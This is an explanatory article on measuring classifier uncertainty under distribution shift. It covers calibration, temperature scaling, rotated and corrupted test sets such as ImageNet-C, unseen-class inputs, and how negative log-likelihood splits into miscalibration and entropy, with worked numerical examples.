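# Evaluating predictive uncertainty under distribution shift with negative log-likelihood, expected calibration error and entropy distributions

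## Class probabilities, calibration and distribution shift

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a scanned digit, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which give a probability for every class as well as a single answer. These probabilities matter when a mistake would have serious consequences. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) motivates its work with the example of a post office that sorts letters by machine and can pass an envelope to a human clerk when the network gives its reading of the zip code a low probability. This helps only if the network gives lower probabilities to the answers that are likely to be wrong.

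The hard case for a model is distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and later inputs. For example, handwriting may slant, a camera may lose focus, or a picture may show something for which the network has no class. Predictive uncertainty is the doubt expressed in a model's probabilities. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the goal as a model that in effect answers "I don't know" when it cannot make a correct prediction. Experimenters test this by distorting images step by step, or by showing the model classes it never learned, and measuring how its probabilities change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports a large comparison of this kind.

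### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifying network produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and a larger one favours its class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values sum to one. Suppose a network that classifies digits receives a handwritten 1 and produces a logit of 4 for "1", 2 for "7" and 1 for "4", with logits for the other seven digits low enough to ignore. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The full list of probabilities is the predictive distribution. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, here "1", and its confidence is that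 probability, 84%. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the predicted class is correct.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A class whose logit is 2 higher than another's gets about seven times the probability, and one whose logit is 5 higher gets about 148 times, whatever the image shows. The probabilities must sum to one over the trained classes, so an ordinary softmax classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

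A network can assign a high probability to the wrong class when a digit is rotated. Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small image network from 1998, on the MNIST handwritten digits, then tested it on twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. In a similar test, *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a slight rotation lowered the softmax confidence from 99% to 74%, which is sensible for an unusual image, but that at 90 degrees the network classified the 1 as a 7 with 99% confidence. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, report that an ordinary network also gave a high probability to a wrong class for a 3 rotated by 90 degrees.

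Gal and Ghahramani explain the effect with a sketch of a network that separates two classes. Training constrains the network's output only in the region that the training data cover. Far outside that region the network extrapolates, so the logits can move far apart, and softmax then gives one class a probability close to 1. They therefore warn that people often mistake softmax output for a measure of how far to trust a model's answer. Here, "confidence" means only the largest class probability, whether or not it is trustworthy.

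### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Their formal definition of perfect calibration is

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

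where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the correct class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test set can establish this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share precisely the same value. In practice researchers group predictions with similar confidence and compare averages. A model is overconfident if its average confidence lies above its accuracy, and underconfident if it lies below.

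Overconfidence is common even without shift. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of an old five-layer LeNet closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that this happens because training can still reduce the loss after a large network classifies almost every training image correctly. It does so by pushing the probabilities of the correct classes closer to 1, which makes the network more confident than its accuracy on new images justifies.

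A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Suppose a model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% for every image. If the digits are equally common, the model is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence is 10% and it is right 10% of the time, but it cannot tell the digits apart. It also stays calibrated when the images are rotated, because rotation does not change how often each digit occurs. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibration constrains confidence only on average, whereas a user wants to know which individual predictions will fail.

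Proper scoring rules guard against this loophole. A scoring rule assigns a number to a predictive distribution based on which class is correct, and it is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. If smudged digits of a certain shape are a 1 in 70% of cases and a 7 in 30%, no forecast scores better on average under a proper rule than 70% and 30%. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class is a proper scoring rule. Most classifiers minimise a loss based on this logarithm during training.

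### Covariate shift and unseen classes

Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two situations that call for different tests. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label is still one of the trained classes. A tilted or blurred 1, for example, is still a 1. The distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays fixed, an assumption that *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats as something to check. Lehmann and colleagues, who work with satellite and aerial images, add that this description holds only as long as the label can be recovered from the image. Complete cloud cover may leave nothing in the image that identifies the land below.

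Unseen-class inputs belong to none of the classes the network was trained on. Examples are a letter B shown to a digit classifier and a photograph of a ship shown to a network trained only on five other categories. Every class the network can predict is wrong for these inputs, so there is no meaningful accuracy to compare with its confidence.

Under covariate shift, Ovadia and colleagues would like a model's uncertainty to rise as its accuracy falls, and a model that is well calibrated on ordinary data to stay well calibrated on shifted data. If a digit classifier gets 98% of upright digits right and 60% of heavily tilted ones, its average confidence should fall from about 98% to about 60%. They want this extra uncertainty on the assumption that the shift lowers accuracy. A network that reads tilted digits as well as upright ones has no reason to be less confident about them. The amount of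 distortion is therefore a poor guide to the right level of confidence, and a plot of confidence against rotation angle is hard to interpret unless it also shows accuracy.

When test inputs come from classes absent from the training data, a model should ideally predict a flat distribution over the classes it was trained on. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on digits, tested them on letters and expected the predicted probabilities to be closer to equal for letters than for digits. Louizos and Welling consider the ideal prediction for a letter to be exactly uniform, with 10% for each digit, because no letter corresponds to a trained class.

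The stricter version is open to some doubt. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that, among individual letters, the networks in their ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1. It is debatable whether reading a plain vertical stroke as a 1 is an error just because the stroke came from a collection of letters. A flat distribution on letters is also not enough to show that a network performs well, because the program that always assigns 10% to every digit would produce one. Valdenegro-Toro therefore stresses that uncertainty outside the training data has to be compared with uncertainty inside it.

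### Temperature scaling and the limits of held-out data

Developers normally check a classifier on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data that the network did not train on. This works well for estimating accuracy on more inputs of the same kind. It is a weak check on uncertainty, partly because a developer can adjust a model until it looks calibrated on such data. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose, does so with a single number $T$, the temperature:

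$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged. Temperatures above 1 make them more even, and temperatures below 1 make them less even. For the logits 4, 2 and 1 in the earlier example, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 84% to 63%, while $T = 0.5$ raises it to 98%. As $T$ grows, all probabilities approach $1/K$. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property.

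The developer chooses $T$ by running the network, with its weights fixed, on held-out labelled examples and picking the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood. This can greatly improve calibration on similar data. Guo and colleagues reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3 for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

The fitting procedure also limits where the method can be relied on. Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the best temperature, the average loss on the held-out examples equals the loss expected under the model's adjusted probabilities. The fit thus matches the model's average uncertainty to its errors on those examples. If these examples are all upright digits, the fitted temperature does not depend on how the network behaves on tilted ones. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and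 test data all come from one distribution.

Suppose temperature scaling gives $T = 2$, and for a 1 lying on its side the network's logit for "7" is 9 higher than the only other logit large enough to matter. Dividing by the temperature reduces the gap to 4.5, which still gives the wrong answer a confidence of about 99%.

Lehmann and colleagues observed this in 15 pretrained image networks and one untrained baseline. On clear images, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures had an average calibration error of 0.034, and general-purpose networks had one of 0.038, so a standard test would not have favored either group. Under simulated cloud, at the third of five severity levels, the errors were 0.400 and 0.241, respectively. Temperatures fitted on clear images did not help, leaving errors of 0.403 and 0.251. A temperature could be fitted to cloudy images if enough of them had correct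 labels, but the experiment deliberately withheld such images because a developer usually has only clean data at the time of calibration.

### The models and the measures

Other methods average the probabilities from several networks, or from several versions of one network. Networks that fit the same training data tend to agree on inputs similar to that data but can disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three networks classify a tilted digit as 1, 5 and 7, each with 99% confidence, their average gives each of those digits about 33%. Averaging lowers confidence only when the networks disagree, so if all three predict 7 with 99% confidence, the average is also 99%.

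In a deep ensemble, the most direct form of this idea, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks (five by default) separately from different random starts and average their predicted probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times and average the results.

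Variational inference and the Laplace approximation come from Bayesian statistics, which treats a network's weights as uncertain and averages over all the weights that are plausible given the training data. Both methods approximate this average because computing it exactly is infeasible for a large network. Variational inference learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of one fixed value, as in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). A common choice is a bell curve with its own mean and width, which doubles the number of parameters. The Laplace approximation is applied after training. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues describe it in *Laplace Redux* (2021) as a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights, broad in directions where the loss is nearly flat and narrow where it rises steeply.

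Researchers compare these models with three measures. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how much probability a model gave to the correct class. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Both require the correct label to be one of the classes the model was trained on, so they suit tilted and blurred images. Predictive entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the classes. It needs no label, so researchers can also compute it when a model trained on digits is shown a letter.

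## How rotated, corrupted and unseen-class test sets are built

Testing how a classifier responds to shift requires inputs that differ from the training data by known amounts. A photograph taken in fog seldom has a matching one taken in clear weather, so most experiments distort an ordinary test set. Each distorted image keeps its original label, and the experimenter chooses the strength of the distortion. A severity sweep is a series of test sets made by applying one distortion to the same inputs at increasing strengths.

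### The steps of a severity sweep

The experimenter trains the model on clean data, uses clean data for every later adjustment, and then freezes the model. Ovadia and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by the likelihood of held-out clean examples. Lehmann and colleagues fitted their temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset and never refitted them. If the model could adapt to the distorted images, the sweep would measure how well it adapts rather than how it behaves under an unexpected shift.

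The next step is to distort the test inputs at each severity level. For motion blur, Lehmann and colleagues average each pixel with its horizontal neighbours over a width of 3 pixels at severity 1, and 5, 9, 15 and 21 pixels at severities 2 to 5. Their simulated cloud covers about 20% of the pixels at the lowest severity and all of them at the highest. The random parts of a distortion, such as the shape of a cloud, depend only on a fixed seed and the image number, so every method is tested on the same distorted images.

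Networks usually receive pixels that have been normalised using the average and spread of the training images. Lehmann and colleagues distort the raw pixels first and then normalise them with the training statistics, because those are the only statistics a deployed system has. Normalising with the statistics of the cloudy images would undo part of the shift.

The frozen model then classifies every image at every level, and the experimenter stores the whole predictive distribution each time. These distributions and the correct labels are enough to compute NLL, ECE and predictive entropy. Ovadia and colleagues published their models' predictions and code, so other researchers can compare new methods without retraining the old ones.

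The last step is to plot each measure against severity, with one curve per model and the clean test set at severity zero. Training each model several times shows how much of the difference between two curves is due to chance. For example, the MNIST curves of Ovadia and colleagues have shaded bands for the standard error over ten runs.

### Rotated digits and the labels that stop being valid

The simplest rotation experiment uses a single image. Louizos and Welling rotated a handwritten 3 continuously and drew a vertical bar for each angle. Each colour in the bar stands for a digit, and its height is the probability the network gave that digit. The plot shows at which angle the colour for "3" gives way to another, and whether the change is gradual or abrupt. They made one plot for an ordinary LeNet and one for their Bayesian version, which was much less confident about the rotated digit. A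 single image cannot show whether that lower confidence was correct, because accuracy and calibration have to be measured over many predictions.

Later work therefore rotates the whole test set. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) plots NLL and ECE against rotation angle for MNIST digits, a similar set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) rotates all the MNIST test digits in steps of 10 degrees up to 360. The networks were trained only on upright digits and differed mainly in the activation function of their last hidden layer.

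Accuracy in this experiment fell below 20% and then rose again near 180 degrees. Meronen and colleagues think this is probably because 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down. These three digits make up about 31% of the MNIST test set, so a network can regain a good deal of accuracy without learning anything about rotation. However, the NLL of the better-calibrated networks hardly improved at 180 degrees. Meronen and colleagues suggest this is because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 and vice versa.

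A rough calculation makes this explanation plausible. About a fifth of the test digits are 6s and 9s. Suppose a network classifies each upside-down 6 as a 9 and each upside-down 9 as a 6, and assigns the original label a probability of 1%. Each of these images then has a loss of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$, and together they add about 0.9 to the average loss, even if the network classifies every other digit correctly with certainty. The same errors lower accuracy by at most about 20 percentage points, regardless of the network's confidence.

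It is doubtful that a model makes a mistake when it calls a rotated 6 a 9. A person who didn't know the image had been rotated would also call it a 9, and Meronen and colleagues point out that even a correctly calibrated model cannot avoid this kind of error. Covariate shift requires the relation between image and label to stay fixed, but here the rotation has changed it. The test still scores the image against its old label, so the measured NLL is partly a result of how the test set was built.

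Rotating a digit by a small angle leaves its label safe, but at 90 degrees a 6 becomes ambiguous, since a 6 turned one way and a 9 turned the other way look nearly the same. A sweep that stops short of 90 degrees therefore gives the clearest evidence. Experiments with larger angles can leave out the 6s and 9s or report each digit separately. Even then, the angle stops measuring severity somewhere past 90 degrees, because a 0 turned by 180 degrees is closer to the training data than a 0 turned by 90.

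Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, rotated MNIST digits and photographed house numbers by angles from 0 to 350 degrees and reported accuracy and calibration averaged over all angles. This average mixes upright digits, tilted digits that are hard but readable, and upside-down 6s that count as errors when the network classifies them as 9s. It can still be used to compare two models on the same images, but its absolute value is hard to interpret.

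Ovadia and colleagues also shifted MNIST digits sideways, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the other. A large enough shift splits the digit in two, but a shift of 28 pixels, the full width of the image, restores the original, so shift distance, like rotation angle, works as a severity scale only over part of its range.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most sweeps on photographs use a fixed set of distortions that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, and *MNIST-C* (2019) applies 15 corruptions to handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard set partly to stop researchers from picking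 the distortions that favor their own method.

Most of the corruption types imitate effects that occur in real photographs. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise from bit errors, and zoom blur from a camera moving quickly towards its subject. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the distortion within a severity level, so the fog differs from image to image. They saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even those meant to show only noise also contain some compression.

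The types differ greatly in difficulty. Tian and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on each type, and the table gives its accuracy. On clean images its accuracy was 95%.

| Category | Accuracy by type of corruption |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 47%, impulse 57%, shot 59% |
| Blur | frosted glass 59%, zoom 78%, motion 80%, defocus 83% |
| Weather | frost 80%, snow 84%, fog 89%, brightness 94% |
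| Digital | contrast 75%, pixelation 76%, JPEG compression 79%, elastic stretching 85% |

Two types of corruption at the same severity level need not reduce accuracy equally, because each is produced by a separate procedure with its own settings. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the networks' average accuracy at severity 3 fell from 84% to 66% under motion blur, 34% under cloud and 15% under sensor noise. A model should therefore be much less confident at severity 3 of the noise than at severity 3 of the blur. Two models can be compared at the same severity of the same corruption, but one model's calibration at severity 3 is hard to interpret without knowing the corruption type.

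For error rates, Hendrycks and Dietterich make the types more comparable by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{E_{1,c} + \dots + E_{5,c}}{E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{1,c} + \dots + E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{5,c}}$$

ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 57% on brightness and 89% on frosted glass, meaning that it makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet on the brightened images and 89% as many on those blurred by glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a second score that first subtracts each network's error on clean images, because a network that starts out more accurate can do better on corrupted images even if corruption lowers its accuracy by just as much. By this second score, progress from AlexNet to ResNet was negligible. Calibration plots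 need a clean baseline too, and starting the curve at severity zero shows how much of a model's calibration error was there before any shift.

### Combining the results across corruption types

Fifteen corruption types at five severities give 75 test sets per model. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, which gave them 80. These are too many results to compare individually for each method, so researchers summarise them, and the choice of summary can change the conclusion.

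A plain average over types gives one curve per model. For the network in the table, the average accuracy is 75%, which is lower than its accuracy on 11 of the 15 types, because it does much worse on the three kinds of noise and the frosted glass. The average also depends on which types are in the collection. With only one kind of noise, the same network would have a higher average. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions weighted by how often they occur in the real world. A plain average uses equal weights in place of those frequencies, which nobody has measured for most applications.

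For each method and severity, Ovadia and colleagues draw a box plot of the 16 results, one for each corruption type. The box spans the middle half of the results, and lines extend from it to the lowest and highest. The plot shows whether a method is well calibrated on all types at severity 4, or on most types but very poorly on one. It does not show which type that is, or whether two methods fail on the same one, so a separate plot for each type is still useful when the boxes are long.

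Averaging over severities also hides how a model's performance changes as the distortion gets stronger. A model that performs well under mild distortion and then degrades sharply can have the same average as one that declines steadily. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that model rankings can change with severity, using seven levels of the ImageNet-C contrast corruption as an example.

The remaining option is to pool all the corrupted images into one large test set and compute each measure once. If every corruption type has the same number of images, the pooled NLL equals the average of the separate NLLs, because NLL is an average over images. The ECE can change a lot. Suppose a model has 80% confidence on every image, and is right on 65% of the noisy images and 95% of an equal number of brightened ones. Its calibration error is 15 percentage points on each set. Its accuracy on the pooled set is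 80%, which matches its confidence, so the pooled ECE is zero because overconfidence on the noisy images cancels underconfidence on the brightened ones. If the sets are equally large and the confidence groups are the same throughout, the pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the separate ECEs.

Pooling also makes the sample look larger than it is. If 10,000 test images have 80 distorted versions each, the resulting 800,000 images are not independent, because all 80 versions of a photograph show the same object. Testing more distortions covers more of the range of possible shifts, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 10,000 original images.

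### Classes the model never learned

The simplest way to get unseen-class inputs is to take them from a second dataset. For a digit classifier, the usual choice is notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J in many typefaces, in the same size and format as MNIST digits. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it is often SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street. The CIFAR-10 classes are all animals and vehicles, so a house number has no correct class.

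SVHN images differ from CIFAR-10 images in almost every way, including colour, composition and subject. A model could become less confident on them because they look unusual, yet still fail to notice an unfamiliar kind of object in a familiar kind of picture. Meronen and colleagues therefore also used CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much closer in style to CIFAR-10's.

Hiding some of a dataset's classes during training also produces an unseen-class test set. Louizos and Welling trained on the airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer of CIFAR-10, and kept the dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks for testing. Both halves come from the same collection, so image quality and format don't distinguish them. However, some hidden classes closely resemble trained ones. Trucks resemble automobiles, for example, and it is not obvious how uncertain a model's prediction for a truck should be when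 "automobile" is the nearest label available.

The method also works for text and DNA sequences. Ovadia and colleagues trained a text classifier on newsgroup posts from 10 of 20 topics, then tested it on posts from the other 10 and on sentences from an unrelated collection. They call the posts on the held-out topics "shifted", but these are unseen-class inputs in the sense used here, because no label the classifier was trained on is correct for them. They also trained models to classify DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on sequences from 60 other classes.

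NLL is undefined on unseen-class test sets because it is computed from the probability of the correct class, and a digit classifier's predictive distribution has no entry for the letter B. Setting the missing probability to zero would give every model the same infinite score, since minus the logarithm of zero is infinite.

ECE fails in a less obvious way, because a program will return a number if every prediction is marked as wrong. Accuracy is then zero in every confidence group. If $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in group $b$, and their average confidence is $\text{conf}_b$, the formula becomes

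$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert 0 - \text{conf}_b \rvert = \text{average confidence}$$

When every test input belongs to an unseen class, every prediction is wrong, so expected calibration error is just the model's average confidence. It also cannot reach zero, because even the best possible answer, equal probabilities for all ten digits, gives an error of 0.1. Researchers therefore report the confidence directly, or the predictive entropy.

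Unseen-class inputs have no correct label among the model's classes, but one way to include them in an accuracy measure is to count every prediction on them as an error. Ovadia and colleagues do this on a mix of ordinary and unseen-class inputs, and plot the accuracy of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The curve shows how accurate the model would be for a user who accepts only confident answers. It also depends on the mixture. The same model looks much better with nine ordinary inputs for each unseen-class input than with equal numbers of both.

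### Sweeps on advertising data

A severity sweep needs only an input that can be corrupted in steps. Ovadia and colleagues built one from the Criteo dataset, which contains 37 million records of online advertisements and is used to predict whether the user clicked. Each record has 13 numerical features and 26 categorical features, whose values are called tokens. The researchers replaced each token with a random new one at a fixed probability, which is the severity. At 75%, a record keeps an average of 6.5 original tokens. This roughly imitates a live system, where tokens appear and disappear over time.

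The label stays valid here in a different sense from the label of a blurred photograph. Corrupting the record doesn't change whether the user clicked, but it gradually removes the information needed to predict the click. About a quarter of the advertisements in the data were clicked, so as the tokens become meaningless, a well-calibrated model's predicted click probabilities should move towards that rate, apart from what the model can still learn from the 13 numbers. A model that always predicts "no click" would be right about 75% of the time, so Ovadia and colleagues replace accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one.

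### Collected shifts

Some test sets contain new photographs instead of distorted old ones. Researchers collected ImageNet-V2 by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs selected because a standard ResNet-50 misclassified them. The images in both sets are labeled with ImageNet classes, so NLL and ECE can be computed on them.

Neither ImageNet-V2 nor ImageNet-A has a severity scale, and neither contains the same scenes as the original test set. If a model is less accurate on ImageNet-V2, it is hard to say which property of the new photographs caused the drop. ImageNet-A's photographs were also selected using ResNet-50, so low accuracy is expected from similar networks and is little evidence of how often such photographs occur. *CNS-Bench* raises a related difficulty with ImageNet-R, a set of ImageNet objects in other styles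 such as drawings, where shape and perspective change along with style. Its own synthetic images change gradually and keep more of the original layout.

Evidence so far is mixed on whether synthetic sweeps predict behaviour on collected images. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same set of street images. They used synthetic corruptions at severity 3 and real photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, average performance on the synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with performance on the real photographs.

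The correlation for single conditions varied widely. It was 0.87 between synthetic and real snow, even though the two look different to a person, but only 0.35 between synthetic and real fog, and 0.27 between the brightness corruption and real night scenes. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. A corruption's name and appearance are therefore poor guides to which real condition it represents, and an average over many corruption types is safer than any single type.

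These correlations are about how accurately models label pixels. They do not show that a model well calibrated under synthetic fog will be well calibrated under real fog, and there is reason to doubt that findings about accuracy carry over to calibration. When Lehmann and colleagues compared model rankings on clean images with rankings under simulated cloud, the ranking by accuracy was partly preserved, but the ranking by calibration error was almost entirely lost. Even if the correlation is high, models could keep the same order in real fog and all be far more overconfident than the sweep suggested.

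### Training on distortions that resemble the test

A sweep tests a network on unfamiliar inputs only if its training data did not include the same distortions. Many developers use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, such as cropped, mirrored or rotated ones. A digit classifier trained on rotations of up to 45 degrees will probably have good accuracy and calibration at 30 degrees, but because 30 degrees is not a shift for this network, the result would not measure its behaviour under a distortion that its developer did not anticipate.

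Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions and to say so clearly if they do. They cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other blurs, so a good score on a corruption used in training can overstate general robustness. They allow training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise, although uniform noise looks a lot like the Gaussian noise in the test. Choosing a temperature or any other setting by its results on the test corruptions can also overstate robustness, even if the network never trains on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply one extra corruption in each of the four categories for choosing such settings.

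The rule is harder to apply to models pretrained on huge collections of web images. These collections include images with fog, motion blur and heavy JPEG compression, and a researcher who downloads a pretrained model usually cannot find out how much of each its training data included.

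## Negative log-likelihood as the shift grows

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on one number per test input, the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct classes $y_1, \dots, y_N$, it is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A correct class given a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum, 50% adds 0.69 and 1% adds 4.6, so lower scores are better. Some papers omit the minus sign and report the log-likelihood, for which higher is better. The quantity $e^{-\text{NLL}}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct classes, which is often easier to picture. For example, an NLL of 0.308 corresponds to 73%.

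A model that gives all $K$ classes equal probabilities scores $\ln K$ on every input, which is 2.303 for ten classes, 4.605 for 100 and 6.908 for 1,000. If a model's NLL is above this value, treating all classes as equally likely would be better than using its probabilities. When some classes are more common than others, a constant forecast of the class frequencies is a stricter reference. Users clicked about a quarter of the Criteo advertisements, so a constant forecast of 25% scores 0.562, while equal probabilities score $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Both references are horizontal lines on a plot of NLL against shift severity, because the labels are the same at every level.

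### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a classifier with ten classes always gives confidence $c$ to the class it predicts and splits the rest evenly over the other nine. Suppose also that when it is wrong, each of those nine classes is equally likely to be the correct one. If its accuracy is $a$, its expected NLL is

$$-a \ln c - (1-a)\ln\frac{1-c}{9}$$

On clean images, models A and B both have an accuracy and confidence of 0.95, and their NLL is 0.308. A distortion then lowers their accuracy to 0.50. They still predict the same class for every image and differ only in confidence. Model A keeps its confidence at 0.95 and scores 2.622, which is worse than assigning every class equal probability. Model B lowers its confidence to 0.50 and scores 1.792. The table compares the two models as the shift grows, with B's confidence always equal to its accuracy.

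| Accuracy | NLL of model A | NLL of model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.080 | 0.940 | 0.140 |
| 60% | 2.108 | 1.552 | 0.556 |
| 50% | 2.622 | 1.792 | 0.830 |
| 10% | 4.679 | 2.303 | 2.376 |

Model A's NLL rises linearly, by 0.051 for each percentage point of accuracy lost. It passes 2.303, the NLL of uniform guessing over ten classes, when accuracy falls to about 56%, which is still far better than guessing. Model B's NLL reaches 2.303 only at 10% accuracy, when it is guessing. But B's NLL also rises steeply, and at 50% accuracy it is almost six times its clean value, even though B's probabilities are exactly right.

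### Miscalibration and lost information

The expected NLL splits into two parts that explain these numbers. Take all the inputs for which a model gives the same predictive distribution $q$, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of them whose correct class is $k$. Their average cost is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \ln q_k = \sum_k \pi_k \ln\frac{\pi_k}{q_k} \; + \; \Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big)$$

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true frequencies to the stated probabilities, which measures miscalibration because it is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. The second term is the entropy of the true frequencies, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the forecast is known. Averaging the sum of the two terms over all forecasts gives the NLL of the whole test set. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. *Reliability,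 Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that every such rule splits this way, each with its own versions of divergence and entropy.

At 50% accuracy, the true frequencies are 0.5 for the predicted class and 0.5/9 for each of the others. Model B states exactly these probabilities, so its calibration term is zero and its whole NLL of 1.792 is entropy. For model A, the calibration term is

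$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.95} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} = 0.830$$

All of model B's rise in NLL, from 0.308 to 1.792, is lost information, meaning that its forecasts narrow down the label much less than they did on clean images. A rising NLL curve therefore does not by itself show overconfidence. Even for model A, most of the rise under mild shift is lost information. At 80% accuracy, A's NLL has risen by 0.771, and only 0.140 of that is miscalibration.

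The second term measures the uncertainty about the class that remains once the forecast is known. The lost information may still be in the image, and another network might classify the same tilted digits without difficulty. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls this term the refinement error and describes it as a measure of how well a model can tell the classes apart, regardless of over- or underconfidence. An engineer can reduce the calibration term by adjusting the probabilities afterwards, but reducing the refinement error requires a model that tells the classes apart better.

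Bröcker splits the entropy term into uncertainty minus resolution. The uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast of the class frequencies, which is $\ln K$ if the classes are equally common. The resolution is the amount by which knowing the forecast reduces that uncertainty. In the example, both models have a resolution of 2.303 − 1.792 = 0.511. Model A does worse than a forecast of equal probabilities because its calibration penalty of 0.830 exceeds its resolution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses the names miscalibration and discrimination for what Bröcker calls reliability and resolution.

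The same NLL can also split differently between entropy and miscalibration. Suppose model B's errors all fall on one class, so that every digit it wrongly reads as a 1 is a 7. The loss on each error is still $-\ln(0.5/9)$, and the NLL is still 1.792. But the true frequencies are now 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "7", which have an entropy of 0.693. The remaining 1.099 is miscalibration, because the model should have put the other half of its probability on "7", even though its confidence still equals its accuracy.

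NLL also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. At 50% accuracy, a version of the model with 80% confidence and one with 20% confidence both have an NLL of 2.015.

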